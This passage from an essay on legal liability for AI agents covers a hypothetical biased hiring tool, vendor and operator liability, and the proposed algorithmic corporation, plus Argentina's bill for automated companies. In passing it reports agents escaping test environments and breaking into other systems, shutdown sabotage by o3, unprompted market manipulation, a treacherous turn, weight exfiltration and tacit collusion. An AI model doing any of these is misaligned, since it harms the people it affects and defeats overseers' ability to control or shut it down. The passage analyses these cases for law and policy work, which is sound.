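*Product liability* covers faulty designs and missing warnings. The hiring agent's seller may face such a claim if it never warned customers that the agent could train and deploy models. But these claims usually require physical injury or property damage, and US courts disagree on whether software is a product. Courts also tend to avoid holding the maker of a sound component liable for what someone else builds with it. Anita Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, objects that this doctrine assumes somebody chose the components in advance. In the hiring case, only the agent chose Q2.

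*Agency law* makes a person answerable for those who act on their behalf. An employer, for example, is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. This rule is hard to apply to AI agents because the employee must have committed a legal wrong, and an AI agent has no legal duties to breach (O'Keefe 2025, *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*). A court could instead ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. O'Keefe doubts that this comparison will work for long, since no human can delegate work to copies of themselves.

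The rules work better when the "agent" is a company. Derek Mobley sued the US company Workday, saying that employers using its screening software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal court in California let him pursue a discrimination claim against Workday as the employers' agent. According to Mobley's complaint, the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, a task employers would otherwise have given to their own staff. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated, but the ruling means a vendor can't assume that only its customers will be sued.

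### Autonomy as an excuse

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from defending themselves by arguing that it acted autonomously. The word "modified" covers people who make derived models. If the hiring company recruited in California, none of the three parties (the company, Q's publisher and the stranger) could use this defence for what Q3 did. Each could still argue that someone else caused the harm or that the harm was unforeseeable.

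In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the airline's chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC* (October 2026), writes that the US Federal Trade Commission considers companies responsible for their agents under consumer protection law, though criminal hacking laws may not reach as far.

In the UK, the regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October 2026, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), outlines how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how the regulators will work together as more people use them. The DRCF's November letter to ministers (DRCF, 2026) sets out what the regulators expect of firms that sell such agents.

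The competition regulator had already told businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, first published in March, that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if someone else designed or supplied it. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. These rules protect consumers, so a rejected job applicant would have to rely on employment law, but the same reasoning applies to her.

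On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over incidents in which agents under test escaped their test environment and broke into other organisations' systems. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects talk of "rogue" AI and argues that the agents' conduct was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI had said in August that it was building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring.

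California doesn't need to establish which agent did what, because all of them were OpenAI's. It is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, a claim about harm to rights that the community shares. The number of agents could still affect the penalty. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. The state names two defendants and alleges more than 80 losses of control, one of which involved about 700 agents. Counting each loss of control as a violation would give about $400,000, and counting each agent in that one incident would give about $3.5 million. A court could instead count misleading statements or the people they misled, which would make the number of agents irrelevant.

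### The rejected applicant's claims

Suppose the applicant took two years off to care for a child, and Q3 marked her down for it. Her strongest claim is against the hiring company. EU equality law forbids job criteria that put one sex at a particular disadvantage unless the employer can justify them objectively. She doesn't have to prove that the company intended to discriminate or identify the model at fault. Once she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the company has to prove that it didn't discriminate.

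How large a disparity appears depends on the statistic used. Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply, and 80 of the women and 20 of the men have taken a career break. Q3 invites 10% of those with a break and 40% of everyone else, which comes to 176 women (35.2%) and 194 men (38.8%). The women's rate is 91% of the men's, which would pass a common US rule of thumb with a threshold of 80%. The effect of the criterion itself is much clearer, because it applies to 16% of the women and 4% of the men and cuts their chances by three quarters.

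She probably can't get these figures without the company's help. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, but that a court may count the employer's refusal to disclose any information against it.

Her claims against the others are weaker. The table covers both EU and US routes.

| Defendant | Possible claim | What she has to prove | Main obstacle |
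|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring company | discrimination | that the criterion disadvantages women | the company holds the data |
| Seller of the agent | discrimination as the employer's agent; negligence | that the seller took part in the screening, or should have prevented or warned of the risk | it sold a general agent and did not run Q3 |
| Q's publisher | negligence | that Q already had the fault and careful testing would have found it | others changed Q twice before it ranked anyone |
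| Stranger who published Q2 | negligence | that Q2 brought in the fault and the stranger owed her a duty of care | the stranger may be anonymous and could not foresee this use |
| P's laboratory | negligence | that P's conduct in building the tool, or a habit S learned from P, led to her rejection, and that the laboratory was careless | P did not rank anyone |

The seller's position depends on where Q3 runs. Workday allegedly carried out the screening for its customers, but the hiring agent built a tool and handed it over. If Q3 ran in the seller's cloud and the company received only a ranked list, the seller's position would be much closer to Workday's.

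If the company can pay, the applicant usually doesn't need the other defendants, but the company needs them if it wants to share the cost. Its contract with the seller may cap what it can recover, and open-weight licences usually disclaim all liability. Those terms bind the company but not the applicant, who never agreed to them. If the company goes bankrupt, she has to trace the fault herself.

### Missing logs, unknown parents and several vendors

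An expert could trace the fault by testing each model on pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break. Suppose that, out of 200 pairs, Q rejects only the CV with the break in 4, Q1 in 10, Q2 in 60 and Q3 in 36. These results would suggest that the fault came mostly from Q2 and that Q contributed little. They would also show that the company could have found the problem in an afternoon.

If the agent deleted Q1 after the merge and the stranger has taken Q2 off the website, the expert can test only Q and Q3. Those tests would show that the fault arose somewhere between the two, but not whether it came from the company's data, the stranger's data or the merge.

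Even when every model is available, a merge can cause a rejection that neither of the combined changes would have caused alone. Suppose applicants need 70 points for an interview, and she would have scored 75 without a penalty for the break. Q1 and Q2 each take off three points, and the merge applies both changes in full, so she scores 69. With only one of the changes, she would have scored 72 and got an interview. The stranger can fairly say that Q2 would not have rejected her, and the company's data experts can say the same of Q1. Since the company's agent combined them, the company should bear most of the loss.

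Logs would record why the agent chose Q2 and whether it tested the merge, but they may not last long enough. Claude Code, for example, keeps its transcripts for 30 days by default, while a claim under the new EU directive can begin up to three years after the injured person learns of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The directive's presumption does not fully solve this, because it penalises a defendant for failing to disclose evidence at its disposal, and a company whose software deleted the logs a year earlier can say it has none.

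The problem is worse when several vendors are involved. Suppose the recruitment agency's reference-checking agent passes the job to a third company's agent. The third agent reports that the applicant "left suddenly", and Q3 marks her down further. Anita Srinivasan points out that most such exchanges leave no usable record, so a court cannot divide the blame. The hiring company may not know that the third agent exists. AB 316 stops all three companies from blaming the software, but does not determine how much each should pay.

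### Proposals for closing the gaps

One proposal is to make everyone who contributed to the harm jointly and severally liable, as the EU directive already does for defective products. Suppose the applicant's loss is €30,000, and a court holds the company 50% responsible, the stranger 40% and the seller 10%, but nobody can find the stranger. If the company and the seller pay only their own shares, she receives €18,000. Under joint and several liability she receives the full €30,000, and the company and the seller cover the stranger's €12,000.

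The objection to joint liability is that a company with money can end up paying for harm it barely influenced. This is a serious concern for Q's publisher, which might stop releasing open weights, but a much weaker one for the hiring company, whose agent chose to use a stranger's model. It is therefore fairest to hold those who built or ran the finished system jointly liable, and to hold publishers of its parents liable only for faults they could have found.

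Another proposal is *strict liability*, which applies even if the defendant took reasonable care. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the choice between strict liability and negligence as a core dispute over agents. Suppose an operator's agents cause €100,000 of harm a year, and checks that cost €20,000 would prevent half of it. Either rule gives the operator a reason to pay for the checks. The victims bear the remaining €50,000 of harm under negligence, while the operator bears it under strict liability. Strict liability therefore also gives the operator a reason to start fewer agents, which matters when one request can start a thousand.

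Blycha and colleagues object that operators would need a way to manage and insure this liability, without which the risk would discourage companies from using agents. Insurers can't easily price the risk if nobody records what the agents do. A law could start with caps on damages and compulsory insurance for high-risk uses, and raise the caps as insurers gather data.

The proposals also disagree about who should be strictly liable:

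- *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post, would choose whoever runs the model, including an open one. In the hiring case, P's laboratory would answer for the orchestrator and the company for Q3, so the two would argue over whether the harm began with the building of Q3 or its use.
- Anita Srinivasan suggests, as one option, presuming that the developer of the orchestrating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise.
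- The think tank interface points to the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from a car's occupant to the manufacturer or software developer once the car is autonomous enough.

The car comparison is weak for derived systems. A car's developer can usually update the driving software and knows what it is for, but the agent's seller may never learn that Q3 exists. The better candidate for liability is whoever can inspect, restrict and stop the whole tree of agents, which in the hiring case is the company. If the seller hosts everything and gives the company no access to the logs, the seller should be liable instead.

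The third proposal is a duty to keep records. Anita Srinivasan would require a log of every handoff between agents, showing which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. She would combine these logs with a standard way to identify each agent. Some of the technology already exists. OpenTelemetry, an open project for monitoring software, has published common formats for recording agents' actions and tool calls.

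Storing logs for a long time conflicts with privacy, because they would contain applicants' CVs and references. Companies could reduce this problem by encrypting the logs and opening them only when there is a complaint. The duty to keep logs also needs a penalty, or a company with something to hide would be better off losing them. The EU could extend its presumption of defect to cases where a company failed to keep evidence it should have kept, and national courts could treat missing hiring records in the same way.

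An expert could not tell from a log of messages why Q3 penalises career breaks, because the cause is in the weights. The company should therefore also have to keep Q1, its copy of Q2 and the merge recipe for as long as an applicant can sue. The files would cost little to store, and an expert could use them to repeat the test on pairs of CVs years later.

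## Whether the law should treat AI agents themselves as units

The rejected applicant could sue only people or companies, although an agent chose Q2 and made the merge. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law will also have to act on AI agents directly, so it must first decide where one agent ends and the next begins.

### Thin and thick identity

Their story about the home network also involves AIs other than Claude and its 17 copies. Alexa, which runs the house's other devices, coordinates with them. The small open-source agents consult MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service with its own AIs, and pass data back to the Claude and GPT agents, which work out new settings together. Somewhere in this chain, an AI gets onto nearby networks by entering default passwords. When the FBI arrives, Claude, GPT and Alexa all say they followed the householder's instructions, and MeshBoost says its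 AIs only relay what users supply.

*Thin identity* ties each act of an AI to a human principal. Suppose a stranger told a GPT model to take over home networks by offering to optimise them, and a householder's Claude accepted the offer. Thin identity would let the FBI trace the attack to the stranger. Banks are similarly required to know who their customers are. Identifying the person responsible is harder with AIs because anyone who uses them has a reason to stay untraceable, and starting a new instance is far easier than stealing an identity or setting up a shell company.

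*Thick identity* picks out the agents themselves, as lasting units with coherent goals, which turns the goals test of sameness into a legal rule. Arbel and colleagues use two identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why the boundaries have to follow goals. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. But if each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to everything so that Betty stays free, and the law has to punish both. Likewise, whether to penalise one Claude or all 18 depends on whether they share their goals.

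### Why human liability might not be enough

The argument for thick identity starts from the limits of supervision. An agent's goals come from its training text and training rewards, the provider's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever it encounters during the task. No single person controls all of these, and a person who checked every decision would lose the benefit of using an agent. Arbel and colleagues cite trading agents that, without being asked, developed pump-and-dump schemes, in which a trader drives up a price and then sells.

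One comparison is to a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. The company may be liable if it hired carelessly, but the law also punishes the employee, who knew the plan and could have chosen not to carry it out. A law that applied only to Walmart would leave out the person best placed to prevent the killings.

The next step in the argument is that agents respond to incentives. They already adapt to obstacles, for example by trying another tool when one fails or moving work to the cloud when the local hardware is slow. A fine that takes away resources is another obstacle. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation where readers can change the legal penalties and see how language models change their choices. This is some evidence that models weigh penalties they know about, but it doesn't show that an agent in the middle of a long job would consider a lawsuit nobody had mentioned.

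An incentive also has to reach the right agent, as the twins show. So if people cannot fully supervise agents, and agents respond to incentives, the law needs to be able to tell agents apart.

Strict liability would give an operator a reason to start fewer agents or choose a safer model, even if the operator could not practicably have prevented the harm. The claim that human liability deters nothing in such cases is true only of negligence, and it is the weakest step in the argument for thick identity. A law could therefore influence what agents do without identifying any of them, provided that the operator can be found and can pay. The case for thick identity is strongest where the operator is abroad, bankrupt or dead.

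### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues propose the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, a new kind of company that humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they are, and a sale of the company would take effect only once it was publicly recorded.

At the start, one or more AI managers would receive a private key, a secret code for signing the company's acts. The law would recognise an act as the A-corp's only if it carried a valid digital certificate. The managers could also issue tokens, which are narrower permissions that they could limit by time or amount and later withdraw. In the home-network story, one Claude could have a token to inspect settings but not change them, another could research optimisation services without paying for any, and a third could spend up to $100. The GPT model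 could only read the settings.

A bank receiving a payment order would check the signature against a public registry, much as a web browser checks a website's certificate, and confirm that the token covered the payment. The bank would not need to know whether two instances are the same agent. If something went wrong, an investigator could follow the token back to the key, the A-corp and its owners. This registry would list the company and its permissions, however many agents it used, whereas the AULA scheme described earlier would give every agent its own entry in a legal register.

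An A-corp could not excuse itself by arguing that a sub-agent had exceeded its instructions, because the law would not recognise the sub-agent as a separate actor. The A-corp's owners would normally lose only what they had invested. Courts could reach their other assets if they had given the company too little money, mixed its funds with their own, used it to hide fraud or ordered the wrongdoing. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability partly because it would attract people to the scheme.

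They don't expect voluntary use of A-corps to be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, and a buyer of illegal goods would rather not check credentials. They therefore think the law should eventually require agents to act publicly only through A-corps, and require businesses to check that they do. A business that failed to check might share liability for any resulting harm. A lighter version would apply only in areas such as finance, healthcare and driving.

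This would work well for contracts and payments, where the other side can refuse an unsigned request. It would work less well for the intrusion in the story, because a router with a default password does not require a certificate. The scheme would identify the culprit only if the same agent had signed something else, such as a payment to MeshBoost, or if its A-corp had logged the connection.

### Would scarce resources give an A-corp one set of goals?

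A certificate shows which company acted, which establishes thin identity for signed acts. Thick identity also requires the AIs inside the company to behave like a single agent. Arbel and colleagues expect this to happen without anyone designing it, because an agent needs money and computing power to achieve any goal, and the A-corp would hold both.

One mechanism is the keyholder's incentive to protect its budget. Suppose a Claude instance that holds the key wants to book its user a flight to Istanbul, and a second instance, with a different prompt, wants to book one to Copenhagen. If the first instance gives the second full access, the first may lose the budget. It will therefore give the second only small jobs, such as finding a taxi to the airport, until it has reason to trust that instance. Wide powers would end up with AIs that share the keyholder's goals.

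The other mechanism is selection. Some keyholders will trust the wrong AIs, and their A-corps will waste money on conflicting projects and close. The A-corps that remain will be those whose AIs work toward the same goals. Arbel and colleagues sum up the idea as "markets for personal identity".

The evidence for this is mostly an analogy with ordinary firms, which promote trusted staff and go bankrupt when badly run. No A-corp exists yet, so the idea is untested. The analogy is also looser than it seems, because a manager who steals from an ordinary firm can go to prison or lose a career, and those penalties help to hold the firm together. An AI inside an A-corp has no legal existence, so the law can punish only the company. Arbel and colleagues call that same arrangement perverse in the Walmart example. They would reply that an AI manager can watch its subordinates more closely and cheaply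 than a human one, which is plausible but also untested.

The threat of losing scarce resources also deters wrongdoing only if the company has enough to lose. Suppose a shortcut saves an A-corp €2,000 and has a 10% chance of causing €100,000 of harm. An A-corp with €100,000 has an expected loss of €10,000 and should avoid the shortcut. One with €10,000 has an expected loss of only €1,000, so the shortcut is profitable on average. Selection would eventually remove many of the poorer companies, but each of their victims would have received only a tenth of what they were owed. Minimum capital requirements or compulsory insurance would help, and neither depends on the theory of goals.

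#### Short-lived agents

An agent that will soon stop running may have little reason to protect the company's future. In the home-network story, the agents report back after twenty minutes and the FBI arrives three months later. If the managing instance's only goal was a faster connection, a later fine would not interfere with that goal.

Arbel and colleagues expect selection to favour AIs that care about their A-corp as a whole, because those companies should run better. That may be true of an A-corp that trades for years, but it is much less likely for one that a householder sets up for a single job, which will end before selection has had time to work. The owner could instead put one long-running manager in charge of every job, but the deterrent would then depend on that manager and not on the agents doing the work.

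#### Shared weights

Copies of one model might share goals, or each copy might aim to achieve the goal itself. Arbel and colleagues see a hint of shared goals in tests by Palisade Research, where OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt warned that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend their self-interest to copies. This inference is shaky because o3 also resisted less when researchers replaced "yourself" with "the machine" in the prompt, so wording alone affects resistance a good deal.

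They add that their scheme works whether or not copies care about each other, provided the copies are inside the same A-corp. But a popular model would run in many A-corps with different owners. Suppose copies of one model manage 1,000 companies with €50,000 each, and all pursue a shared goal. If a court takes everything one company has, the copies together lose 0.1% of their resources. The law would be treating one agent as 1,000, the same mistake it would make with the second pair of twins.

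The A-corp does at least give safety researchers something definite to test, because records show whether a company still exists. Whether a model "survives" a shutdown is unclear if nobody knows which unit matters. The scheme would also hinder a model that copied its weights to a secret server, because the copy would have no company through which to buy computing power. It would not stop a copy that stole computing power or bought it from a seller who did not check who was buying.

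#### Collusion between A-corps

Arbel and colleagues hope that A-corps that profit from trade will defend the legal order against rogue ones. But the same interest in profit could lead them to fix prices. Companies that run on the same model might do so without exchanging messages, if each can predict what the others will charge. A regulator would see coherent companies with separate owners and keys, and their certificates would not reveal the price-fixing. Competition authorities would have to look for it in the prices, as they do now.

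### Objections

Arbel and colleagues' proposal may seem to treat software as if it had wants and fears, but they mean only behaviour. A bacterium changes course as the nutrients around it change, and nobody has to suppose that it is hungry. This answers the objection that A-corps assume consciousness. But the theory needs agents that can anticipate a penalty, and a bacterium only reacts to what is already there.

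A more serious worry is the *treacherous turn*, in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to pursue harmful goals openly. An A-corp could hasten this by letting the AI build up money. The reply is that the AI would otherwise gather resources in secret, whereas courts can seize a company's assets. Having a legal way to pursue its goals would also give the AI more to lose by rebelling. These are good reasons to prefer visible wealth to hidden wealth while courts can still enforce their orders, but these safeguards would offer little protection against an AI strong enough to ignore a court, which is the case the objection is about.

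A-corps could also come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues respond that the profits from automation might otherwise go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps, limit their size or keep them out of critical sectors. Those measures depend on voters and legislatures still being able to impose them on very rich companies.

Other scholars would keep duties with humans and firms. Arbel and colleagues quote Jack Balkin's view that the law's key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings, and cite a similar view from Ryan Calo. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argue that technical and commercial systems already restrain agents, and that the firms deploying them should stay responsible. Herbosch considers legal personhood for agents less appealing because agents still need to consult humans constantly. Arbel and colleagues call this point dated, and the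 fact that agents can now complete longer tasks supports them.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since an A-corp is itself a firm with human owners. In practice, they differ over who pays when the company's money runs out. An A-corp usually limits the operator's loss to the investment, whereas otherwise the operator's whole wealth is at stake. Until someone has shown that agents protect a company's assets as the theory predicts, it is safer to keep the operator fully liable and adopt only the keys, tokens and registry. That would provide thin identity without reducing anyone's reason to be careful.

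Lynn LoPucki takes the strongest opposing view. In a 2018 law review article, *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki argued for banning companies run by algorithms because they would be useful mostly for crime, and suspected that they would move to whichever country had the loosest rules. Arbel and colleagues respond that disclosure and certificates make crime harder to hide, and that large countries could refuse unregistered companies access to their markets and computing power. Their response applies only to A-corps as they have designed them, because a government could grant the legal status without the safeguards.

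### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina may treat AI agents themselves as units. On 29 May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to rewrite the country's companies law. El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* notes that current law does not provide for a company without persons. *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the Argentine law firm Marval, says the bill would allow a company to do business entirely through AI agents and have no employees. Such a company would have to include the word "Automated" in its name.

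Under Argentina's plan for AI-run companies, an automated company would be liable, with its own assets, for harm that its AI agents cause. Human shareholders would be optional (Stanciuc, 2026, *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*). The most autonomous form is modelled on a *decentralised autonomous organisation*, which runs on rules and records stored on a blockchain. It would still need a human legal representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at its formation. This wording appears to mean that only the company's assets would cover later harm.

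In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib support making the company answer for its agents. But they see the bill's compulsory name as a label that doesn't control the agents. The bill includes no registry of keys and no disclosure of the real owners, so a victim may be unable to discover whose agents did the damage.

Two other provisions of the bill would make this problem worse. One would let a company with a single owner own another such company, so a chain of them could separate the agents from any human. The other would bar public registries from adding their own conditions, so officials could not demand the missing information.

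The historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked the plan soon after Milei defended it in the *Financial Times*, warning that legal personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and his co-authors reply that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration, disclosure and revocable credentials would keep them under control. The bill includes none of these safeguards, so their reply defends the A-corp but largely concedes Harari's point about Argentina.

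Diario Judicial (2026), an Argentine legal newspaper, raises the further problem of attributing intention, responsibility and proof when a business has no human operators. A rule that the company pays settles only part of this, because a court still has to decide whose conduct to examine if a claim depends on carelessness.

The government's text was still a bill on 2 October, when Abel (2026), in *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA*, saw it as reflecting some leaders' fascination with technology more than a real business prospect. Another bill in Congress, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies but includes rules on identifying their real owners.

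### An A-corp for the hiring tool

Suppose the hiring company had set up an A-corp with €50,000 and given the orchestrator the A-corp's key. The orchestrator would issue 20 tokens, 12 for sub-agents on P that may run training jobs and eight for sub-agents on Q that may only read CVs. Q3 and S would become the A-corp's property.

| Question | What the A-corp would settle | What it would leave open |
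|---|---|---|
| How many agents acted? | one company, for legal purposes | whether the 21 agents shared one goal |
| Who is behind them? | the registered owners | which people count as owners if the hiring company has thousands of shareholders |
| Which agent chose Q2? | the one whose token authorised it, if the A-corp logged the choice | nothing is signed if the website lets anyone download Q2 |
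| Are Q3 and S new systems? | nothing | the AI Act's tests still apply |
| What caused the unfair ranking? | nothing | experts still have to test Q, Q1, Q2 and Q3 |

The main benefit is that one unit would still exist after the job. The sub-agents would be gone when the applicant complained, but the company that had used them would remain, with its records and money.

The main danger is that others would shift liability to an A-corp that might be unable to pay in full. If an A-corp with €50,000 counted as the tool's provider under the AI Act, it would have the provider's duties, and ten applicants with claims of €30,000 each could recover only a sixth of their losses from it. They could still sue the hiring company for discrimination, because it is the employer that turned them down. But someone injured by the warehouse robot might be able to sue only the A-corp, if it had retrained the robot's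 controller and the robot's maker had forbidden retraining.

The threat of losing the €50,000 would probably not have changed what the orchestrator did, either. Its task was to speed up the screening, and it finished before anyone was rejected. The owners stood to lose the money, and they could have told it to compare applicants with and without a career break before finishing.
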